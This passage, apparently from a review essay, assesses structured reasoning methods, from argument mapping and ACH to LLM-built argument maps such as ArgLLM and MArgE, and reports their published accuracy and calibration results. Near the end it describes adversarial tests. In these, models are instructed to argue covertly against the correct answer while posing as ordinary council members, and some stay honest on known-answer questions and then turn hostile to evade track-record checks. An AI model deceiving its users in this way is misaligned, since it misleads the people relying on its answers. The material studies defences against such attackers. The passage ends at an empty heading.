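*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested the simplest part of these methods, listing reasons. Participants chose between two possible answers to general-knowledge questions and estimated how likely their choice was to be right. People tend to be overconfident on such questions. Some participants had to write reasons for and against both answers before choosing, and their estimates matched their accuracy much better.

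In a second experiment, participants chose an answer and then wrote a reason that supported it, a reason that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration, but writing a supporting one didn't. The researchers suspected that people who have picked an answer look for ways to justify it and neglect the other evidence. If so, people asked for a supporting reason would only be doing what they already do.

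No formula combined the reasons in these experiments, so the improvement came from having to think of them. A supporter of the bus lane who has to think of con C may therefore benefit more than one who finds it on the map, particularly if a language model filled in both sides.

### Learning to draw argument maps

The evidence that argument mapping improves reasoning comes mainly from teaching. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 Princeton students attended a seminar in which they worked together to diagram the arguments in books and journal articles. Their scores on the logical reasoning section of the US law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than those of a control group of 56. A gain of that size would take an average student past about three-quarters of the control group. Markers who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also scored the seminar students'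 essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than the control group's, although with a wide margin of error (0.26 to 1.48).

The seminar included coaching and personal feedback, which could have helped without any diagrams. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) cites a 2007 meta-analysis that found a smaller gain. In that analysis, a one-semester course with argument mapping raised critical thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations at best, compared with other courses.

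*The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* is more informative about the diagram itself, because it compared mapping with other ways of organising a text. After eight weeks, students who drew maps scored higher than a control group on evaluating arguments and on inductive reasoning. But they did no better than students who wrote hierarchical summaries, so the benefit may come from working out how the parts of an argument fit together rather than from the diagram.

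Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, also cite evidence that university students and intelligence analysts scored higher on tests after training than before. Attributing such gains to the training requires a comparison group, because people can improve just by taking the test. In one experiment, students trained in rational thinking improved at evaluating arguments as much as students trained in a reading technique did.

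None of these results is about calibration. A student may learn to recognize that the case for the bus lane depends on the pilot road resembling the permanent one, and still not know whether this dependence should lower the probability by 5 percentage points or by 40.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies use a method that does turn reasons into scores. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Its central steps are:

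1. List the possible explanations as the columns of a table. Exactly one of them should be true.
2. List the evidence as the rows.
3. Rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

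Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. If only negative ratings count, A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so B ranks higher, although four of the five pieces fit A very well and almost nothing fits B.

ACH doesn't define "consistent", but one natural reading is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If ratings from −2 to +2 stand for probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, the evidence has a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066 under A and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.026 under B. It therefore favours A by 2.5 to 1, whereas ACH ranks B higher.

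The rule seems to be based on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan, for example, refutes "all swans are white". But most questions for a council or an intelligence agency involve claims like "this lane will shorten journeys", which one disappointing traffic count doesn't refute.

ACH can take account of evidence that favours A if raters give it a negative score for B. A defender of ACH could argue that they should, because such evidence is inconsistent with B. In the example, raters scored the evidence as neutral for B, so the method discarded it.

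The totals also depend on how readily a rater uses −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against A and three pieces count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. The first analyst rates each of B's three pieces −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, for a total of −5, so A and B tie. The third uses −1 throughout, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

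### A trial with intelligence analysts

US and UK government handbooks recommended ACH before anyone had properly tested whether it made analysts more accurate. In a trial published in 2018, researchers randomly assigned 50 UK analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to two groups. One group took its scheduled ACH training first and had to use the method. The other group could work however it liked and took the training afterwards.

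The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a man from an invented region belonged to. They knew the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had 12 clues, such as his age group and whether he used social media, and knew how common each was in each tribe. The correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, calculated by Bayes' rule with the clues treated as conditionally independent.

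| | ACH | Own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Average error of each probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and real usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The first three differences could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that ACH made the analysts worse. But it gives no sign that ACH improved their probabilities. Random numbers would have had an average error of 0.33. The excessive totals are a case of the unpacking effect. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile pair of tribes, the two probabilities added up to about 1 in both groups.

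Analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which clues were useful, probably because they had to compare each clue with every hypothesis. But among them, those who judged the clues well were hardly more accurate about the tribes, while in the other group better judgment of the clues went with more accurate probabilities. The table seems to have helped people assess the evidence, but the summing rule gave them no good way to use what they had learned.

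In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. The ACH group hadn't followed all the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed. In the other group, 80% had put the clues into a similar table without being told to. The trial therefore mostly compares the official way of using a table with the analysts' own, and provides little evidence on whether a table is better than no table.

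### Correcting and averaging the answers

The largest improvements in this trial came from correcting and averaging the analysts' answers after they had finished. The researchers adjusted each person's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 1. Answers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, add up to 1.2, so each loses 0.05. This adjustment cut the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each answer by the total instead cut it to 0.13. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, and averaging three people's answers achieved most of that gain.

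These figures are less impressive when compared with two answers that need no analysis. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 0.135. Copying the population shares and ignoring all 12 clues would have produced an error of 0.095, about the same as averaging the answers of 50 trained analysts. The researchers also found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because averages of corrected random numbers settle near 25%. The analysts' averages did contain some information, since larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random numbers.

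A council could correct its scores in the same way if it mapped a claim and its negation separately. The two maps scored 0.46 and 0.37 because both counted a lack of studies as a con. The correction would change these to 0.55 and 0.45. The scores would then be consistent, but both maps would still include the mistaken con.

### Vaguer evidence

Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence doesn't arrive as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried to address this in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They had 227 Canadian graduates judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, described as "likely" or "highly likely" to be right, and two informants with official reliability codes. Participants first said what probability each description meant to them, so the researchers could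 calculate what each person's own numbers implied.

In one case, the background check and an informant of unknown reliability pointed to a street artist, while a completely reliable informant pointed to a gang member. Someone who takes these descriptions to mean 75%, 55% and 95%, respectively, should give gang membership a probability of 84%.

Participants who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) gave probabilities no closer to those implied by their own numbers than participants who used no method. Both groups were far too cautious. Their own numbers implied probabilities that were on average 0.33 away from 0.5, but the probabilities they gave, once corrected to add up to 1, were only 0.13 away. ACH users were also slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that differed only in which suspect type each clue favoured, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

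Participants who used ACH also gave weight to uninformative claims in their ratings. If a participant thinks an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, the informant's claim should have no effect. Such claims had about 30% as much effect on the ratings as claims the participant considered certain, so three worthless informants could nearly cancel out a perfect one. The control group may have made the same error, but it gave no ratings that could be checked.

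This experiment measured whether people were consistent with their own numbers, but not whether they were right. Karvetski and Mandel also summarise an experiment that did measure accuracy, in which people judged the hypotheses before and after using ACH. A group's average judgment was more accurate before its members used ACH than after, and the gap grew with group size, possibly because a shared method leads people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. For instance, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

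Two experiments published in 2024 tested the table and the rule separately. In the first, 161 staff and students at a UK university saw 12 pieces of evidence about two hypotheses, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Those who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely than chance would predict to rely only on supporting evidence. Neither the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses as columns, nor plain text had this benefit. The finding needs to be replicated, but designers can't assume that every tidy layout will help.

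In the second experiment, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets received similar tables. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on support, and 15% relied only on inconsistencies, as ACH recommends. Most participants therefore didn't show the bias that ACH is meant to correct. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their conclusion when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with 33% of those who relied only on inconsistencies, though that group had only nine people.

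### BARD: teams that build Bayesian networks

The best result for a structured method comes from BARD, short for "Bayesian argumentation via Delphi". Its users build a Bayesian network by choosing the variables, drawing the arrows and entering the probabilities, and the software does the arithmetic. They then try out different scenarios and write a report. At each step they must finish their own version before they can see anyone else's. This rule comes from the Delphi method, in which people give their judgments separately, see what others think, and revise.

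*Individuals vs. BARD* reports a trial with 256 people. The researchers randomly assigned 198 to 25 teams that used BARD and 58 to work alone with ordinary office software. The BARD users had only two hours of initial training. Those who worked alone had a general guide to good reasoning and lessons in pen-and-paper probability, which were enough in principle to solve every problem exactly.

The measure of success was Glass's Δ, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the control group.

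| Problem | Main difficulty | Glass's Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | Basic probability | 1.6 |
| Kernel error | Explaining away | 2.2 |
| Cyberattack | Dependent evidence | 1.4 |

These very large effects occurred on the kinds of problem that DF-QuAD and similar rules fail on. About half the participants dropped out over the five weeks, at similar rates in the two groups. Scores were still low, with teams earning 41% of the available points and individuals 17%. Markers gave points for explanations as well as for correct probabilities, and BARD prompted its users to include things that people often leave out of reports. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect more complete reports rather than more accurate answers.

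More importantly, the problems supplied all the probabilities. In the bus-lane example, this would mean telling the council how often pilots succeed for lanes that work and for lanes that don't. BARD's users had to arrange such numbers correctly and let the software combine them. The analysts who disagreed about COVID-19 were not given the probabilities, and they disagreed largely about what those should be. One of the BARD team's priorities for future research is to study problems in which people must estimate the probabilities themselves.

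### The software or the team

The trial compared teams that had the software with individuals who didn't, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the software and how much from teamwork. Teams have an advantage even without software, because they can choose their best report. About five people were active in each BARD team in a typical week. If five people write reports separately and the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A team that could always recognise its best report would therefore achieve much of BARD's effect without a network. Real teams would choose less well, but the trial didn't test how well they choose.

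An earlier experiment gives cleaner evidence for the software. Individuals who used a version of BARD without group features earned 48% of the points, against 32% for individuals with a word processor, a Δ of 0.8. Δ rose to 1.4 when the researchers counted only the answers to the explicit questions, not the explanations. Building the network and having a computer do the calculations helped people who already had the right inputs.

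The BARD team suggests that working in groups adds to the benefit, since Δ roughly doubled from 0.8 to an average of 1.7. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams scored lower than the individuals in the earlier experiment (41% against 48%), and Δ rose mainly because the control group scored much lower (17% against 32%). The earlier participants worked in a laboratory and could earn bonuses for good answers, which may explain the difference in scores.

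There is better evidence that one part of the group process, seeing other people's diagrams, is useful. In another experiment, people proposed a structure for a network, saw structures they believed came from teammates, and could then revise their own. The revisions were substantially better, so this step can help people choose variables and arrows, which a formula cannot do for them. To separate the effects of the group and the software fully, researchers would need to compare individuals and groups, each with and without the software.

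BARD was one of four systems in CREATE, a US government programme funded by the intelligence research agency IARPA. IARPA arranged an independent test of all four against ordinary working methods, using volunteers who received little compensation. So many dropped out, whichever system they were using, that the test ended early without useful data. IARPA points instead to a practical use of SWARM, another of the four. In April 2020, about 100 Australian researchers used it to produce, in three weeks, a report on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Experts were evidently willing to use such a platform under pressure, but this doesn't show whether it improved their conclusions. Dropout is also a risk for a city that asks residents to fill in a detailed map, because it will have even less power to keep them taking part.

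### Forecasts that have to match the arguments

Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks come closest to the weighted argument maps in this field, because they use DF-QuAD. Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022), in *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, designed them for groups that update a forecast as news arrives. The formula doesn't produce the forecast. It checks whether each person's forecast fits that person's opinion of the arguments:

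1. Someone proposes a probability, such as 75% that the Tokyo Olympics won't take place in 2020 as planned.
2. Others add arguments that it should be higher or lower, with pros and cons under each.
3. Each person rates the pros and cons, and DF-QuAD scores the "higher" and "lower" arguments from a starting score of 0.5.
4. The software subtracts the average score of the "lower" arguments from that of the "higher" ones. The result is the person's confidence score, between −1 and 1.
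5. The person's own forecast has to move in the direction of that score, and by no larger a proportion of the proposed probability.

A user with a confidence score of −0.5 can therefore lower the forecast from 75% to as little as 37.5%. If they enter 30% or 80%, the software blocks the forecast until they change it or their ratings, or add an argument. The group forecast is an average weighted toward users with better past Brier scores.

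The last condition sets different limits for a claim and its negation. If the proposal is 10% and a user has a confidence score of 0.5, the user can forecast at most 15%. If the group had asked whether the event *won't* happen, the proposal would be 90% and the same opinions would give a score of −0.5. The user could then forecast as low as 45%, which is a 55% chance that the event will happen. People with strong new evidence for an unlikely event would first have to persuade the group to debate a higher proposal.

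Irwin and colleagues tested the method by simulating it on four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They had 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users, but no ratings of arguments, so software inferred the ratings from the comments. If a user hadn't mentioned an argument, their rating of it was set to 0.5. The rules blocked 82% of the forecasts, and the simulation replaced each with the nearest permitted one.

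| Debate | Original Brier score | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.526 |

Scores improved in three debates and got worse in one. The paper's text describes an average reduction of 33%, but the scores in its table don't support this. The four original scores average 0.217 and the four new ones average 0.214, although the table gives the new average as 0.204. In the fourth debate, both versions did much worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

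Even this small gain may have little to do with the arguments. Each simulated round's proposal was the average of that round's forecasts, so the limit on the size of a change pulled outlying forecasts towards the average. That lowers people's average squared error even if the arguments contain no useful information. A fairer comparison would be with forecasts pulled in by the same amount without using the ratings.

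The method also runs on a web platform, Arg&Forecast, and the same team's *Argumentative Forecasting* (2022) describes an implementation to support forecasters. Irwin and colleagues report that people in a user study contributed more arguments, responses and forecasts. This helps a debate site, where too few votes can make a rating meaningless, but more participation doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

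*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) developed the idea into a formal property, "argumentative coherence", which requires a person's forecast to fit their reasoning, and evaluated the effect of enforcing it on human forecasters. A mismatch is worth asking about. If a resident rates the pilot 0.9 and the neighbouring town 0.1 but gives the bus lane only a 40% chance, one of those numbers may be a mistake. The resident may also know something that isn't on the map, and the 40% could then be their most accurate number. If the software rejects it, the resident can most easily get it accepted by lowering the rating of the pilot. The map then contains a false rating and still lacks the resident's argument.

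## Tests of maps built and scored by language models

When a language model writes and rates the arguments, researchers can test weighted argument maps on thousands of questions with known answers. Most tests measure how often the map's verdict is right, and a few also check whether its score works as a probability. The most useful comparison is with the same model answering the question directly, because building a map takes many more calls to the model.

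### ArgLLM compared with asking the model

In ArgLLM, the simplest of these methods, the model writes and rates the arguments, DF-QuAD combines the ratings into a score for the claim, and a score above 0.5 counts as "true". A one-level map has one argument for the claim and one against it, although the prompt allows the model to answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. A two-level map adds one argument for and one against each of those two, which makes six in all. The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or the model's rating of it.

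Freedman and colleagues tested this on 500 claims from each of TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim. Half the claims in each set were true. They ran seven models on all three sets and GPT-4o on the medical claims alone, giving 22 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows averages of their published accuracies.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model reasons in writing, then answers | 68.9% |
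| Model answers true or false | 67.3% |
| Model states its confidence, with a cut-off at 50% | 66.4% |
| One-level map, claim starts at the model's rating | 66.7% |
| One-level map, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% |

A map that started at 0.5 was less accurate than asking a plain true-or-false question in 21 of the 22 combinations. GPT-4o, the largest model in the test, got 85% of the medical claims right when asked directly and 74% with this map. Adding a second level of arguments raised average accuracy to 62.2% for maps starting at 0.5 but lowered it to 66.0% for the other maps.

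Starting from the model's own rating closes most of the gap, mainly because that rating already answers the question. A model that only stated its confidence averaged 66.4%, so adding the arguments gained about 0.3 percentage points. The formula also makes a confident starting score hard to overturn. If the model rates a claim at 0.8, the con argument must score more than 0.375 higher than the pro argument to change the verdict to false.

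This weakens the case for ArgLLM as an explanation. The verdict follows from the numbers on the map, but the most influential number is often the starting score, which comes without reasons.

Besides accuracy, the method aims to let people correct a verdict by editing the map. Freedman and colleagues show a StrategyClaim example in which the map wrongly labelled a claim false. One attacking argument relied on a fallacy, and lowering its rating from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. But they chose the example knowing the right answer, and they left tests with human users for later. Without those tests, we don't know whether people who edit a map correct more verdicts than they make wrong.

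ArgLLM rates each argument by itself. *ART* (2026) also compares arguments in pairs and adjusts their ratings to fit those comparisons, which made it more accurate than ArgLLM in most of the paper's tests. The paper calls this adjustment "calibration", but comparing arguments with each other can't show how often claims with a given score are true.

### Merging arguments from several models

Ng and colleagues' method, MArgE, draws on the knowledge of more than one model. Three small models each write up to three arguments about a claim, software merges them into one map, and GPT-4o-mini rates the arguments. The team tested it on the same three kinds of claim.

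| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Merged one-level map, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| Three separate two-level maps vote, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim | 81.1% | 78.5% | 66.9% |
| Merged two-level map, GPT-4o-mini also rates the claim | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The starting score matters most here too. Having GPT-4o-mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. With that change, the merged map did better than GPT-4o-mini alone on two of the three sets but worse on the medical claims, perhaps because the small models lacked the medical knowledge to write useful arguments. Merging the arguments also worked better than taking a vote across three separate maps, so pooling the models' arguments seems to have some value.

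Ng and colleagues also tried merging similarly worded arguments from different models. This should reduce double counting, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. When several models produce the same argument, that may be weak evidence that the argument is good. The result doesn't show that duplicates are harmless, though, because accuracy doesn't reflect a duplicate that pushes a score from 0.7 to 0.9 without changing the verdict.

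### Predicting who won a debate

Han, Xiong and Ma ran the largest recent comparison, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. They used 2,186 cases from six collections of debates and discussions, with any mention of the result removed, and asked these questions:

- Did a reply on ChangeMyView change the original poster's mind?
- Did the "pro" side win a debate on the website DebateArt?
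- Did the affirmative side win a debate in CEDAR, a Chinese collection?
- Did the side in favour gain more audience support in an Intelligence Squared (IQ2) debate?
- Did the petitioner win a US Supreme Court case?
- Did a Wikipedia discussion end in a particular decision, such as deleting the article?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments with extended reasoning switched off. The team also used Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

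| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4% |
| Majority of five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 77.0% |
| Redesigned map, two levels | 78.4% |

ArgLLM did about 10 points worse than DeepSeek answering directly. On the CEDAR and IQ2 debates, it scored close to chance, at 51.7% and 48.6%. The team tested only the version that starts at 0.5, which was the weaker version in Freedman's experiments.

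The redesigned map differs from ArgLLM in three ways. First, it ties arguments to the participants. For each speaker, DeepSeek reads their statements, writes an argument from their perspective and marks it as a support or an attack. At the second level, it writes one more support and one more attack for each speaker and chooses which first-level arguments they apply to. Second, DeepSeek rates each argument's validity separately from the strength of its link. Third, the claim starts at Perplexity Decider's probability instead of 0.5.

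| Starting score | Ratings of arguments and links | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | Separate | 78.41% | – |
| Perplexity Decider | Combined | 76.72% | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | Separate | 74.75% | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | Combined | 72.37% | 6.04 |

The map in the last row has the same neutral start and combined ratings as ArgLLM but is 7.7 points more accurate. Tying arguments to speakers therefore seems to help a lot, although the redesign also allows more arguments and doesn't require one on each side at the first level. Rating arguments and links separately also helps, as expected given the problems a single rating causes.

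Most of the final accuracy comes from the starting score. Perplexity Decider alone reached 77.0%, and the map added 1.4 points. When the starting score came from DeepSeek's own answer instead, the map raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.3%. The published percentages imply that the map got 31 more cases right than Perplexity Decider, 22 of them Supreme Court cases. On the Supreme Court cases, a simple majority of five DeepSeek answers was more accurate than the map, at 83.6% against 81.0%.

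The map helped when Perplexity Decider's confidence was low. When the decision model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the map corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported change in accuracy implies that this group contained roughly 1,270 cases. In the other 900 or so, the map must have produced a net gain of about 39 correct answers, or 4 percentage points. It might therefore be sensible to draw a map only when the direct answer is uncertain.

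The comparison also offers some support for using the DF-QuAD formula, rather than a model, to combine arguments and ratings that are already available. When DeepSeek gave its own verdict from the same arguments, links, ratings and starting score, its accuracy was 75.1%, 3.3 points below the formula's.

Most of these tasks measure persuasion or victory, not truth. In one IQ2 debate, on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, support for the motion rose by 19 points. Perplexity Decider had given this outcome a probability of 0.385, and the map raised it to 0.526, correctly predicting the result. Two of the arguments that mattered were doubts that the opponents' emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. Those doubts are relevant to a forecast of the vote but not to whether sport should allow the drugs. City officials who want to use a map to predict whether a bus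 lane will work need evidence from tests on factual questions.

### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

Han, Xiong and Ma also tested fact-checking methods that first retrieve passages from the web. One was ArgRAG, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, which treats each passage as an argument with a starting score of 0.5 and uses quadratic energy to score the claim. The table shows accuracy on three sets of claims, with ten passages per claim.

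| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek reads the passages | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| ArgRAG with rated arguments and links | 69.2% | 68.8% | 81.0% |
| Redesigned map, applied to passages | 69.5% | 76.4% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG was less accurate than DeepSeek reading the same passages on all three sets, and less accurate even than DeepSeek with no passages. On every set, its accuracy was slightly lower with ten passages than with five. Double counting could explain this, since search results often repeat each other, but the lower-ranked passages may also be worse. The redesigned map did better, but it beat DeepSeek reading the passages only on DeepFact-Bench. On that set, Jev, a decision model and Perplexity Decider's counterpart in these tests, scored 86.0% from the passages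 alone.

The team had more success when it used the map to sort the evidence and left the answer to DeepSeek. A decision model rates each passage's credibility, and where two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. The software marks the passages that survive these attacks, and DeepSeek reads all the passages, with the marks and credibility ratings, before it answers.

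One claim was that a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article reported that the man had torn his oesophagus by vomiting. The decision model gave the article a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article defeated the headline. DeepSeek answered "yes" when given only the passages and "no" when also given the marks.

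This method reached 80.3% on CONFACT, about 2 points better than DeepSeek reading the passages, but did no better on the other two sets. It often added nothing, because in 93.5% of the DeepFact-Bench cases no passage defeated another. When the team used the method only if at least one passage was defeated, and otherwise let DeepSeek answer normally, the combination beat DeepSeek alone on all three sets by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

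### Training a model to rate arguments

None of these systems uses a model trained to supply numbers for DF-QuAD. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* tests whether such training improves the ratings. Its maps have one level of arguments, and each claim starts at 0.5. The verdict is false for final scores up to 1/3, true from 2/3, and uncertain in between.

For each training claim, the software computes the map's score and its squared distance from the correct value, which is 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. This squared distance is the Brier score with an extra category for uncertain claims. Because DF-QuAD is a simple formula, the software can work backwards from the error to adjust how the model rates each argument. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with 1,000 labelled claims.

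| Method | 750 mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, best trained version | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Map with untrained ratings | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Map with trained ratings, best version | 67.7% | 47.1% |

The AVeriTeC column averages accuracy across the three verdicts, so guessing would give about 33%. Training raised the maps' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, to nearly that of direct answers on AVeriTeC and slightly above it on the mixed claims. The best version differs between the columns. On the mixed claims, one version reached 67.7% while the other three stayed between 58% and 59%. Training the model to write better arguments added at most 2 points, and nothing on average when combined with trained ratings.

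The mixed claims may also be easier than they look, because the true and false ones come from StrategyClaim while all the uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics. A model could score well partly by picking out the claims that sound like debate topics.

Training also changed how well the ratings tracked argument quality. The researchers had GPT-5 write arguments of decreasing quality and checked whether the ratings followed that order. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.88 for the untrained model's ratings and 0.71 for those of the most accurate trained version. Extra training on argument quality raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the mixed claims fell to 58.4%. The ratings that produced the best verdicts were therefore a worse guide to argument quality than the untrained model's ratings, which is a problem if people are supposed to inspect the map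 and dispute its ratings.

### Accurate verdicts with uncalibrated scores

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) tested whether ArgLLM's scores work as probabilities. They compared ArgLLM with several ways of combining the answers of a "council" of three models, running each of 1,500 claims from TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and MedClaim three times. The council members first answered separately, then had two rounds in which they could challenge each other, concede or propose a new answer.

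| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the council | 73.4% | 0.160 | 0.212 |
| ArgLLM | 78.8% | 0.165 | 0.199 |
| Track record, one reliability per model | 75.1% | 0.016 | 0.181 |
| Track record, error rates for each answer | 75.8% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

ArgLLM was the most accurate, perhaps partly because the model that rated its arguments was stronger than any member of the council. But its scores were off by 16.5 percentage points on average, about as much as the majority's share of the vote was. Even when all three council members agreed, which suggests 100% confidence, they were wrong 18% of the time.

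Stan and Napoletano explain ArgLLM's error by noting that its score measures the margin between the two sides. If a model rates the pro argument at 0.9 and the con argument at 0.8, a claim that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.55. The model might be right in 80% of such cases, because it usually recognises the better argument even when both sound good, but the formula has no step that would raise the score to 0.8 to match.

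On questions with more than two possible answers, ArgLLM also lost its lead in accuracy. It builds a map for each option and picks the option whose map scores highest. On PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, it got 51.6% right, compared with 61.9% for a majority vote. On MMLU, a four-option exam, it got 56.5% right, compared with 77.0% for the vote. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.37 on both.

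ArgLLM's poor calibration on the true-or-false claims could be fixed. The researchers used cases with known answers to recalibrate every method by isotonic regression, which replaces each score with an observed frequency while keeping the scores in the same order. ArgLLM then had the best Brier score as well as the highest accuracy. Its Brier score must have been below 0.172, the recalibrated score of the better track-record method. ArgLLM's original scores distinguished true claims from false ones but were on the wrong scale.

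### Weighting speakers by their track record

The track-record methods ignore the text of the arguments. They count which answers each council member proposed, conceded or challenged, and weight these moves by how reliable that member was on earlier questions. If each member gives one answer to a true-or-false question, a member with reliability *r* gets this weight:

weight = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

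A member who is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one who is right half the time has a weight of 0. A member who is right 25% of the time has a weight of −1.10, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. Adding the weights gives the log-odds, as in Bayes' rule with independent evidence. The more detailed version estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, which can show, for example, that a member often calls true claims false.

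In one published example, two hostile members argued that a true claim was false. The third said it was true, switched to false when challenged, and then switched back. The hostile members had poor records, so their moves added 1.18 and 0.24 to the log-odds that the claim was true, and the third member's moves added 0.71. The total of about 2.12 gives a probability of 0.89 that the claim was true, whereas a majority vote judged it false.

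Stan and Napoletano tested this more widely by instructing one or two of the three models to argue persuasively against the correct answer while behaving like ordinary members. The table gives accuracy on the true-or-false claims.

| Method | No hostile members | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Another model reads the arguments and answers | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
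| Track record, one reliability per model | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Track record, error rates for each answer | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same counts | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

The detailed version did better with two hostile members than with none, because a speaker who is reliably wrong is informative. A logistic regression did nearly as well, and scored higher on MMLU when two members were hostile (74.3% against 72.1%). So the advantage comes mainly from each speaker's record, and less from the formula.

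ArgLLM's accuracy stayed at 78.8% in this test only because it never consults the council. When the researchers gave similar hostile instructions to the model that writes ArgLLM's arguments, accuracy fell by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on the type of question. That model wrote a compelling argument for the wrong side and a weak one for the right side. The model that rated the arguments was not compromised but still couldn't undo most of the damage, so rating arguments by how convincing they are offers limited protection against an attacker who writes convincing ones.

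Without hostile members, the two rounds of debate barely improved accuracy. They changed 353 of 4,500 verdicts on true-or-false claims, correcting 185 and spoiling 168. With two hostile members, discussion lowered accuracy because they talked the honest member out of correct answers. Using only the answers given before the discussion raised the accuracy of the simpler track-record method from about 73% to 93%. This is another reason to collect people's ratings before they see each other's.

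A track record protects only against speakers whose past behaviour predicts their future behaviour. About 25 questions with known answers were enough to learn the records. But when two speakers were honest on those questions and turned hostile afterwards, the simpler method's accuracy fell to 17%, below the 37% achieved by majority vote. Accuracy recovered to 45% if a fifth of the labelled cases came from after the change. Attackers who take turns are also hard to catch, because no single speaker builds up a bad record.

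These limits matter more for a public map than for a council of models. Most residents who comment on a bus lane will never have answered 25 similar questions with known results. A resident with a poor record may have the one piece of evidence that matters, such as a photograph of the faulty sensor, and this method would discard it. A councillor would also get only a list of who said what, with no reasons to examine.

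### When recalibration is possible

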